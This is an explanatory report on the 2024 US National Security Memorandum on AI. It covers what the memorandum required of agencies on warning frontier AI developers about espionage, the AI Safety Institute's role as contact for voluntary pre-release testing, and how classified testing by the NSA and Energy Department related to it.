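# Information sharing between the US government and AI developers under the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

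## What was the 2024 memorandum, and which agencies did it involve?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was President Biden's directive to the US government on artificial intelligence and national security. The White House published it on 24 October 2024, except for a classified annex. Its subjects ranged from visas for foreign engineers and the supply of chips to rules for the military's use of AI. One part concerned the companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems near the cutting edge of performance, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Biden wanted agencies to help these companies protect their technology from foreign spies. He also set up voluntary government testing of the companies' models before release. President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

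### What such a memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch. The title carries little legal weight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), each administration picks its own name for these documents: George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump, in his first term, signed National Security Presidential Memoranda. Many of these documents stay secret for years or decades.

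National security memoranda have the same legal force as the better-known executive orders. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* explains that the substance of the president's action matters, whatever the form of the document. The same opinion holds that, unless its text provides otherwise, a directive stays in effect after a change of administration until a president acts again. NSM-25 therefore did not lapse when Biden left office, but his successor could revoke it. Only Congress could have prevented that, by writing the memorandum's substance into a statute. This was a practical concern from the start because most of the deadlines fell after Biden's departure, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, pointed out. Even a 90-day deadline ran to 22 January 2025, two days into Trump's term.

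The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is addressed to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its orders bind officials, not companies. Biden could use it to order the Commerce Department to offer testing but not to make a developer accept, so the passages on testing repeatedly use the word "voluntary". On a White House background call the day before publication, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' existing safety commitments binding. A senior official replied that work with Congress was continuing and that the memorandum was about "making commitments ourselves as a government".

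Developers gained no claim on the government either, because Section 8 rules out any right enforceable in court. It also makes the whole memorandum subject to existing law and available funding. A company could not, for example, sue under NSM-25 because the government failed to warn it about a spy in its offices. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, still lists companies among the memorandum's four main audiences, alongside federal agencies, allies and rivals, because the memorandum set out what the government wanted for and from companies.

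### Why Biden issued it

The immediate reason for the memorandum was Executive Order 14110, a long directive on the safe development and use of AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave two senior White House officials 270 days to oversee the drafting of a national security memorandum and submit it to the president. The section mostly covers how the military and the intelligence agencies should adopt AI, with what safeguards, and how they should respond to adversaries who use it. The drafters added the provisions on warning AI developers about threats and testing their models before release, which the section does not mention.

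On the day the memorandum was published, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the wider reasoning behind it to officers at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that AI differed from earlier strategic technologies in how fast it was progressing, how uncertain its direction was, and who was building it: "private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government." Public money and research had done much to shape nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but not most of the recent progress in AI. Section 1 of the memorandum makes the same point and adds that much of the necessary computing power and expertise is in the private sector.

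The government and AI developers need to exchange information because each has knowledge the other lacks. In a government weapons programme, the state holds the secrets and employs the people who guard them. With frontier AI, a company holds the technology worth stealing, while the agencies hold the intelligence about who is trying to steal it. An agency may also know a great deal about biological weapons or computer intrusion and still be unable to judge what a new model would add to either, unless the developer lets it test the model.

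A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system, are the thing most worth stealing. Someone who copies them gets the model's abilities without paying for the training. The White House memorandum classes weights as "critical technical artifacts", information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a powerful model. According to the memorandum, foreign states "almost certainly" wanted the products of American AI work, and their usual means of getting them were insiders, investment schemes, research collaborations and cyber espionage. CSIS argued that spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on models makes little sense if China can take them through a cheap espionage campaign. It cited a breach, reported by WIRED in 2022, in which ordinary criminals, presumably less capable than a state intelligence service, took graphics-card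 designs, source code and the login details of more than 71,000 employees from the chip company Nvidia.

### Two flows of information

"Two-way" is a fair description of the arrangement, though the phrase appears nowhere in the memorandum's public text.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) said the memorandum directed agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" to help them keep their inventions secure. Sullivan used nearly the same words, and compared the effort to what the government already did for other parts of the private sector. Such information might concern a hacking group interested in a company's network, or an employee with undisclosed ties to a foreign intelligence service. The memorandum's own wording is more general than either summary.

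Developers were to give agencies their models or access to them. Government testers would examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, ideally before public release. The results would go to the developer, with suggestions for reducing the risks, and to the national security adviser and other agencies where appropriate. This testing was separate from purchasing, and an agency that wanted to use an AI system for its own national security work remained responsible for evaluating it.

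All of this was voluntary for the companies, and it is easy to confuse with a compulsory scheme that came out of the same executive order. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. The Federal Register text lists what they had to report:

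- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster above a certain size also had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and it applied to machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them.

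Executive Order 14110 could require companies to report because a statute authorized it, whereas the testing provisions of the memorandum, NSM-25, asked for cooperation. Under the order, a company sent in its own documents and test results, while under the memorandum it let the government test the model. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) mentions both in its account of the memorandum's origins, and a quick reader could easily confuse them. The memorandum also lasted longer. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months after that.

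### The agencies

The developers' main counterpart was the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Biden made it the primary point of contact for developers on voluntary testing and gave it the lead on unclassified tests. A senior official on the White House call described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter".

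Tests that involved classified information went to agencies with the relevant expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems, had 120 days to develop classified tests, through its AI Security Center, of how much a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department was responsible for testing nuclear and radiological risks, chiefly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The department, rather than the institute, also handled unclassified tests of nuclear risks.

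The White House memorandum divided responsibility for chemical and biological risks among several agencies. Parrish and colleagues assign these risks to the Department of Homeland Security in coordination with others, which simplifies the memorandum slightly. The institute covered them in its unclassified tests. For classified tests, the Department of Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to draw up a plan together. Homeland Security would supply threat information, and Energy would set up a pilot project to provide the facilities. Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

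The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community, was the central body dealing with threats. Its job was to help steer intelligence collection towards foreign threats to American AI companies and chipmakers, and to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. It had no part in testing developers' models.

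Two other agencies seem the natural ones to warn a private company. The FBI investigates espionage inside the United States, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, helps organisations outside the military defend their networks. But the public text gives the FBI only one task by name, publishing unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats, which it shares with CISA, the NSA and the Defense Department. CISA also had a continuing role in applying the institute's guidance. Published guidance is useful, but it is written for everyone, and a company under attack needs more specific advice.

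### Classified and unclassified information

Secrecy rules limit how specific the warnings can be. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Intelligence sources and methods are among the subjects that qualify. Agencies may also restrict some unclassified information.

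A person may see classified material only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information. A clearance alone does not give access to any particular file. An AI company whose security staff lack clearances therefore cannot ordinarily receive a classified warning, even if the matter is urgent for the company.

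Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a business also cannot request its own eligibility determination. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and can do so only if the business needs access to classified information to take part in a contract or agreement. A developer that sells nothing secret to the government may never qualify for sponsorship, even if its weights are a prime target. Foreign investment further complicates clearance. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*, a guide from the Pentagon agency that handles these clearances, defines a company as being under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct the company's affairs in a way that might expose classified information.

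The same barrier affects test results. The institute can discuss an unclassified test freely with the developer, but if the NSA or the Energy Department used secret threat information to build a test, it can tell an uncleared developer only part of what it found. The barrier also limits what outsiders can know about NSM-25 itself. Officials on the White House call said that the classified annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries, so any more detailed orders about warning developers may well be in that annex.

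Agencies have ways around this problem. The White House rules of 2009 tell officials, where practicable, to put classified details in a separate addendum or to prepare a version that is unclassified or classified at the lowest possible level. A warning can then name the malicious software without revealing how the agency learned of it. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to someone without a clearance, but only when there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland. The theft of a company's model would not obviously meet either condition.

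## What did it tell agencies to share with AI developers about threats?

The published text of NSM-25 does not order any agency to warn AI developers about people trying to steal from them. But the White House announced on the day of publication that Biden had given such an order.

In one sentence, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) states that NSM-25 makes collecting intelligence on rivals' operations against the American AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and directs the relevant agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. (Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies.) Sullivan made both claims in his speech the same day and told the officers in the audience that the direction applied to people "like so many of you".

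Neither claim is in the official 21-page version of the White House memorandum, which does not use the words "counterintelligence" or "top-tier". Of the four clauses closest in meaning, three are in section 3.2, on protecting American AI from foreign intelligence threats, and the fourth is in section 3.3, on managing the risks of AI.

### The nearest clauses

| Clause | Who must act | Deadline | Are developers named as recipients? |
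|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2(a): protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats and give "appropriate Government assistance" | No agency named | None | No; the assistance is for "relevant non-government entities" |
| 3.2(b)(i): review the intelligence priorities and recommend changes | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 90 days (22 January 2025) | No |
| 3.2(b)(ii): list the weak points in the AI supply chain and reduce the risks | ODNI, with Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and other intelligence agencies | 180 days (22 April 2025), then continuing | No |
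| 3.3(h)(ii): publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats | Defense, CISA, the FBI and the NSA's AI Security Center | None | No; the guidance is for the public |

Clause 3.2(a) comes closest to telling agencies to share threat information with AI developers. It makes assisting companies a policy goal, and assistance would include a warning about a hacking group or a security inspection. But section 3.2 separates goals from orders. The next paragraph begins "Consistent with these goals" and lists what particular agencies must do, and assisting companies is not on that list. Clause 3.2(a) itself sets no deadline and names no office for companies to contact.

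Janet Egan wrote that data centres treat security as a core part of their business but are unlikely to keep out sophisticated state attackers without more involvement from the national security agencies. Her comment appears in *Noteworthy* (2024), a copy of the memorandum annotated by researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank.

For the 90-day review in 3.2(b)(i), the National Security Council staff, who advise the president, and ODNI had to recommend how agencies could better spot and assess foreign intelligence threats to AI and related industries such as chipmaking. The chip industry had reason to welcome this. Sam Howell noted in the CNAS annotations that several major semiconductor companies had anecdotally reported unprecedented levels of attempted theft of their intellectual property. But Biden did not instruct the government to tell the companies what the review found.

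Clause 3.2(b)(ii) is the best textual support for the fact sheet. It required ODNI and its partners to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain, list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them, and take "all steps, as appropriate" to reduce the risks. An agency could hardly protect a developer on the list without telling the developer it was there. But the memorandum does not define the AI supply chain, and the phrase fits a chip factory or a data centre more easily than a developer's research staff. It also did not require anyone to show the list to the companies on it, and ODNI had good reason to keep the list secret because it would help anyone trying to sabotage American AI.

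Clause 3.3(h)(ii) told the four agencies to publish guidance, "where appropriate", on known vulnerabilities and threats, on how to avoid, detect and reduce them while training and deploying a model, and on building AI into other software. This would provide some of the cybersecurity information the fact sheet promised, but none of the counterintelligence information, which would cover an employee recruited by a foreign service or an investor acting for one. The fact sheet also promised "timely" information, but the clause set no deadline and the guidance covered threats that were already known.

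Two other clause-by-clause readings of the text had much the same result, and neither reported an order to pass threat information to developers. The R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, listed the cybersecurity measures by section number: the review, the supply-chain work and the public guidance. Parrish and colleagues summarised section 3.2 in similar terms.

Section 3.2 also applies to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the group of agencies that examines foreign investments for security risks. The committee was to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to things like training techniques, algorithmic improvements or model weights. This can protect a developer from a hostile investor, but the clause does not require the committee to tell the developer what the agencies know about that investor.

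Other parts of the memorandum do name developers as recipients. Section 2(a), a statement of objectives, commits the government to giving "appropriate safety and security guidance to AI developers and users", but again names no agency or date. The AI Safety Institute was to tell a developer if the government found that its model could seriously harm the public, but that information concerns the model's capabilities rather than threats to the developer. In section 4.1(e)(iv), Biden told the Defense Department and ODNI to keep in touch with AI companies and investors, but this was so the government could learn about new capabilities.

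The memorandum contains no order to warn AI developers about threats comparable to its other orders on sharing information. It sets a 30-day rule for sending test results to the institute, and it tells the Defense Department and ODNI to work on policies for sharing information across the military and the intelligence agencies when a contractor's AI system proves risky.

Agencies could still issue warnings without a clear direction to do so, because Section 8 left their existing legal powers unchanged. A clear direction would have required them to issue warnings.

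### What a top-tier priority changes

The rules for setting intelligence priorities are largely public, though much of what the agencies decide under them is secret. The top-level list is called the President's Intelligence Priorities. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), known as NSM-12, requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that the agencies carry out those priorities. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, Biden wanted the list to inform the agencies' budgets, staffing and other resources, and told a committee of senior officials to meet at least every two years to update it.

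The more detailed document is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. In *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the Federation of American Scientists called it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. ODNI's directive *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, signed in January 2021, sets out how it works. Senior experts take charge of individual topics and recommend how high each should rank. Agencies use a shared set of codes to tie their collection and analysis to the priorities, and consider the priorities when assigning people and planning budgets. ODNI tracks how well agencies respond, and its director reports on this to the president every year.

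If threats to AI companies rise from a middle rank to the top tier of priorities, an analyst who wants to track a hacking group interested in model weights has a stronger claim on staff and equipment, and the agency has to account for what it produces on the subject. This fits Sullivan's explanation that the new priority meant more resources and personnel.

Sullivan was also in a position to know, because he was the national security adviser, and the ODNI directive says the president and the national security adviser determine the top-tier priorities. Biden and Sullivan could have made the decision separately from the public text, which orders only a review. The 2022 White House memorandum also provided a quicker, temporary route by allowing the director to raise any item to "Priority 1" for up to 180 days at a time in response to an emerging threat.

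None of this gives companies any information. Intelligence agencies normally write reports for readers inside the government. Before a developer hears anything, the agency that obtained the information has to agree to release it and find a way to do so within the secrecy rules. The agency may also have a reason not to share it. If it is reading hackers' messages and the company suddenly locks the hackers out, they may guess that their messages are being read.

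The intelligence agencies have separate rules for collecting information and for passing it on. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists directive 204 on intelligence priorities, 191 on the duty to warn, and 209 on "tearlines", the parts of a report written for release at a lower classification. The duty to warn concerns threats to people's lives and safety and would not ordinarily cover stolen model weights. The priorities directive provides for sharing a version of the priorities with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but has no equivalent provision for companies.

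Making a threat a collection priority does not by itself require agencies to tell developers about it. An agency could double its collection on the theft of AI models and send every report to the White House and none to the companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) inferred one from the other, writing that NSM-25 makes collection on foreign operations against the AI sector a top-tier priority and that key government entities "will therefore be tasked" with informing developers.

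### How the claim spread

Much of the trade press attributed the fact sheet's description to the memorandum itself. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* quoted the fact sheet's words as the memo's. MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov (2024) also reported that the memorandum contained the direction to inform developers. CPO Magazine wrote that federal agencies were tasked with sharing threat intelligence with leaders in the field such as Microsoft and Google, but neither document mentions either company.

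Other outlets were more careful about the sentence's source. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributed it to officials, and SiliconANGLE (2024) to the White House. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) listed the memorandum's contents separately from what it had taken from the fact sheet.

The think tanks' summaries also varied. CSIS wrote that NSM-25 extends American counterintelligence work to the main companies in the AI industry, and relied on Sullivan's speech to explain what that would mean in practice. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from researchers at a Georgetown University centre, says more modestly that agencies are to help the industry protect itself from foreign espionage. That is a fair account of 3.2(a), which doesn't assign specific jobs to specific agencies.

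The difference between the fact sheet and the memorandum would have mattered to a company asking for a briefing, because a fact sheet describes a president's actions to the public and is not an order to agencies. An FBI or CISA official who looked in the published memorandum for a duty to share threat information would have found a general policy of assistance and an instruction to publish guidance.

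### The classified annex

The missing order could plausibly be in the classified annex. Clause 6(b)(i) requires several departments to report on their taskings in the memorandum, "including this memorandum's classified annex", so the annex contained orders as well as background. Sullivan would have known what was in it, and could have been describing the public and secret parts together.

Officials on the White House call said the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", which could mean spies breaking into an American laboratory or a foreign army using its own AI. The published memorandum suggests the second meaning, since section 1(a) describes the annex as covering sensitive issues "including countering adversary use of AI". Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Executive Order 14110 had asked the drafters to address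 that subject. The annex could do so without mentioning warnings to developers, though the word "including" means it may cover them too.

There is also no obvious reason for the direction itself to be secret, since the White House announced it publicly. Trump's replacement for the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mentions sharing threat intelligence with companies in its public text. But Biden might well have wanted to hide the details, including which agencies would warn companies, what sources they would use and which companies they thought most exposed.

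Alternatively, the White House fact sheet may reflect a broad reading of the general clauses. The "assistance" in 3.2(a) and the "all steps" in 3.2(b)(ii) could together be read, without much stretching, as an order to share warnings. The fact sheet is similarly broad elsewhere. It describes the AI Safety Institute as industry's primary port of contact in the government, while the memorandum makes it the primary contact only for testing models. Sullivan's speech does little to rule this out, because it came from the same White House on the same day and was probably drafted from the same material.

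The generous reading seems more likely to explain the sentence's claim about informing developers, since it doesn't depend on unseen text and fits how the fact sheet treats the institute. The annex better explains the sentence's other claim, about priorities. Those priorities are normally classified, so any decision by Biden to move AI into the top tier would probably be in a secret document.

Officials announced a direction to inform developers about threats, but the published text does not contain one. The annex held orders of some kind, though the public record does not show whether any of them concerned developers, which agencies they bound, or when they were due.

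The agencies' own reports might answer these questions. The first were due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, with annual reports to follow for at least five years. But they were to go to the president through the national security adviser. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, wrote in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, that nothing in the memorandum required agencies to report to Congress. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, complained in the same collection that the public would have very few ways to see how the new governance arrangements were working. The Justice Department and Homeland Security, which contain the FBI and CISA, were not among the departments required to submit their own reports, although ODNI was to report for the intelligence community, which includes parts of both. When Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, he ordered a new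 classified annex within 90 days and made no provision for publishing the old one.

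## What did it ask of the AI Safety Institute as the developers' main contact?

Biden's public orders on testing were much more specific than anything he published about threat warnings. Most are in section 3.3 of NSM-25, a section of about five pages that gives named agencies tasks and deadlines. The AI Safety Institute received the largest share of these tasks.

### What the contact role covered

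Clause 3.3(c) of the White House memorandum made the institute the developers' main contact for one purpose, "to facilitate voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing", so the role extended past a model's release. The clause gave developers no reason to call the institute about other matters, such as a suspected spy on staff or a researcher waiting for a visa.

The fact sheet left out this limit. So did officials in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), who called the institute the "primary port of call for U.S. AI developers". MeriTalk repeated the fact sheet's version. The law firm Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) quoted the clause but left out its purpose, and referred to the institute's "coronation". CSIS kept the limit, describing the institute as a contact for testing and evaluation.

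The same clause required the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" to lead unclassified testing of AI models before release. Caleb Withers, in the CNAS annotations, contrasted this with the many one-off reports and initiatives in Executive Order 14110. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly how much a model can do without a person directing it. They would also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

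Clause 3.3(e)(iv) gave the institute a second contact role. If the institute or any other agency determined that someone could use a "dual-use foundation model" to significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the primary channel for telling the developer and passing on advice. Executive Order 14110 used that term for large, general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. This role would apply even if the developer had not agreed to a test, such as when an agency discovered the danger in a model it had bought or downloaded.

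The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* calls the AI Safety Institute the "primary conduit" for such recommendations. Because that role is primary rather than exclusive, another agency could still contact the company directly. Biden also set no deadline for delivering the recommendations and did not define "significantly".

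### The institute's own tasks

By 22 April 2025, 180 days after signature, the institute had to pursue testing of at least two frontier models before their release. This was a modest target, since it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* pointed out. The order was also "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute would not have breached it if every company had refused. The tests had to measure whether a model could:

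- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

The institute could add other risks to the list. The last item matters because a model that is poor at hacking might still be able to build one that is good at it.

Covington reads the memorandum as requiring the institute to give its feedback before the developer deploys the model, which would leave time to change it. The national security adviser received the same feedback, so a company that agreed to a test also agreed to let the White House learn of any risks the test revealed.

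The institute had until the same April date to publish guidance for developers on topics including how to measure a model's usefulness for weapons or cyberattacks, how to deal with harassment and impersonation, and how to check that safeguards work. The guidance was to build on guidelines ordered under Executive Order 14110, and NIST had published a first draft on misuse in July 2024. The guidance was voluntary for companies, but federal agencies that released models trained heavily on biological or chemical data had to adopt the relevant parts as far as was appropriate and feasible.

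The institute also had to develop or recommend benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in science, mathematics, writing code and general reasoning. These skills mattered for security even though they are not dangerous in themselves. Withers explained that frontier models in 2024 tended to lose track during long tasks, and that a model that overcame this weakness could become much more useful for hacking or weapons research without special training in either.

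Finally, the institute had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, by 21 July 2025 and at least once a year after that. Each report had to summarise the safety assessments that the institute had carried out or received from others. It also had to cover whether the institute had thought remedies necessary, how well they had worked, and how adequate the testing methods were. Biden did not require the institute to publish the reports.

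### Who tested what

Withers gave two reasons for running classified tests alongside the institute's own. First, specialised data can make a model considerably more capable, and governments hold much of the data relevant to national security, so an unclassified test may understate what a hostile state could do with the same model. Second, a test that uses only public information has obvious limits when assessing a risk such as nuclear proliferation.

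| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Dates for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Ability to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Ability to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April 2025 |
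| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | No agency yet | Joint plan by 22 May 2025; pilot facilities by 21 July 2025 |
| Autonomy, privacy and discrimination | AI Safety Institute | None specified | None |

Biden wanted the NSA's tests to be "rapid" and "systematic", but he did not say how many models it should test or how quickly it should finish. The clause did not require a separate report on the results.

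The memorandum gave the Energy Department far more detailed orders. The department had to try to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, with automated evaluations and a way for human experts to probe a model directly. The classified tests could use "restricted data", the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons. The department also had to create the technical and legal means to bring a company's model into these facilities quickly and securely.

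Energy had 30 days after receiving a model to complete a first evaluation. It would test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material), which would give some idea of what a determined user could add. Energy also had to send the president a yearly assessment recommending any necessary corrective action, including action to protect restricted data, since a model that could work out weapons secrets would threaten secrecy as well as safety.

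Classified chemical and biological tests were to come later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) traces the steps, starting with the joint roadmap, which was to cover the tests' scope and priority and include safeguards against anyone mistaking them for weapons development. That risk is real because the tests involve a government privately asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The memorandum gave Homeland Security only a supporting role, which included helping to interpret results and advising on remedies, although Covington lists it with the NSA and Energy as an agency told to perform classified tests.

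The rest of section 3.3 had less to do with developers. Biden told several agencies to work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. He asked the National Science Foundation to seek agreement among universities and journals on how to publish biological models safely. He told eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety. He also told the military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider whether AI could recover secrets from blacked-out passages in documents.

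The 30-day rule in clause 3.3(f)(i) required agencies to send the institute their test results as far as secrecy allowed, making it the only office entitled to results from every agency that ran tests. The institute had no equivalent duty to send everything back, and shared its own findings with other agencies "as appropriate".

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company finishes a model in March 2025 and plans to release it in six weeks. The company agrees to government testing, which the institute arranges. The institute's staff test the model with hacking exercises based on publicly known software flaws, and they tell the company that it did about as well as earlier models.

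The NSA tests the same model on a classified network during the first two weeks. (Biden told the Energy Department, but not the NSA, to work out how to transfer a company's model, so the parties would have to settle that themselves.) The NSA's testers describe to the model a flaw in water plants' control equipment that the agency knows about and the manufacturer does not. Within an hour, the model writes a program that exploits the flaw. The NSA knows from reading a foreign hacking group's messages that the group needed three months to do something similar.

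The NSA now has 30 days to send the finding to the institute, and secrecy rules determine how much it can include. An institute employee with a clearance, a need for the information and a secure place to read it might see the full report. Even then, the NSA could leave out the hacking group, because the institute can judge the model without knowing about the group. If nobody at the institute qualifies, the NSA can send only a summary, perhaps that the model greatly speeds up attacks on one kind of industrial equipment.

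This was a realistic worry. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examined an OpenAI proposal to have other agencies send classified data to the AI Safety Institute's successor. Khan found that the necessary clearances and channels did not yet exist in usable form, and thought that the problems of sharing intelligence might "dwarf" those of gathering it.

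Suppose the NSA also determines that the model could significantly harm public safety. Clause 3.3(e)(iv) then makes the institute responsible for telling the developer. Nobody at this company has a clearance, so the institute tells it that the model is dangerous in the area of industrial control systems. The institute recommends training the model to refuse dangerous requests in that area, restricting access and watching for misuse. The company does not learn what the flaw was, what the testers asked, or how the model compared with the hackers.

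The company's engineers cannot reproduce the result, so they cannot directly check whether a fix works. The only exercises they have seen are the institute's, which showed nothing unusual. They could change the model and ask the NSA to test it again, though section 3.3 does not require a second test. They might also conclude that the government is exaggerating.

A cleared security chief at the company would help somewhat. The NSA could brief the chief in detail, but the chief couldn't repeat the details to the engineers who have to change the model. The best solution would be for the NSA to tell the equipment's manufacturer about the flaw. Once the manufacturer had fixed it, the NSA might be able to share much more of the test. But the NSA uses secret flaws to spy on foreign networks, and it may not want to give this one up.

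Timing could matter as much as secrecy. If the NSA finishes after two weeks and takes the full 30 days to report, the institute receives the results on day 44. If the company released the model on day 42, the warning comes too late even though every agency met its deadline. The NSA would probably act faster on something this serious, but the clause did not require it to.

Even a complete and timely warning would leave the decision with the company. Section 3.3 gave no agency the power to delay a release.

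### Exceptions to the single contact

The government needed a developer's consent for both classified and unclassified tests, so a developer could let the institute examine a model but refuse to give it to the NSA. Agencies could test open-weight models without asking, because anyone can download their weights.

The institute's role did not cover government purchasing, and clause 3.3(d) let agencies run their own tests before buying a system, even on unreleased models. An air force office that wanted a model to plan aircraft maintenance would therefore deal directly with the developer, possibly while the institute was testing the same model for weapons risks.

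The boundary could be hard to draw. A buyer testing a model's reliability might discover that it is very good at breaking into networks. The 30-day rule covers "safety testing and evaluations", but it is unclear whether a purchasing test counts. If the buyer judged the danger serious enough, clause 3.3(e)(iv) would still make the institute the main channel for telling the developer.

The Defense Department and ODNI also had their own channel to industry under clause 4.1(e)(iv), for learning about new capabilities that would "benefit or otherwise affect" national security work. "Otherwise affect" is broad enough to include dangerous capabilities. A Pentagon official could ask a developer what its next model would be able to do, and the clause did not require the official to inform the institute. The 30-day rule would apply only if the conversation led to a safety test.

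A frontier developer with government customers could therefore have had at least three sets of official contacts: the institute for safety testing, each agency considering a purchase, and the defence and intelligence officials following new technology. The Department of Energy or the NSA might be a fourth if the company agreed to classified tests.

### The case for one civilian contact

Developers had reason to want a single office, since they might otherwise have to explain the same model to several agencies and negotiate terms with each. FedScoop reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the memorandum's emphasis on the institute.

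OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a similar but broader point of contact. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed creating a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". This front door would give both large companies and start-ups access to expertise from across the national security agencies. Lehane also wanted strong protection for any information companies handed over.

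The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), from an industry body whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gave more qualified support. It argued that the government has expertise and intelligence on weapons of mass destruction that exist nowhere else. It asked for voluntary testing and better coordination among the agencies, though a single contact is only one way to provide that coordination. It also asked for test facilities at bodies such as Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the Energy Department.

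Another argument for civilian testing is that it limits the concentration of power. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making the institute's successor, CAISI, the main evaluator of frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the idea. He argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep testing from becoming a licensing system, in which companies need permission to release a model, and that secret testing made that outcome more likely. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Ball's comment and agreed that it was important not to concentrate power in the NSA.

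A developer can dispute an unclassified finding, and outside researchers can check it if the agency publishes it. Neither is easy with a classified finding. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may still feel unable to ignore one, so voluntary testing can become compulsory in practice.

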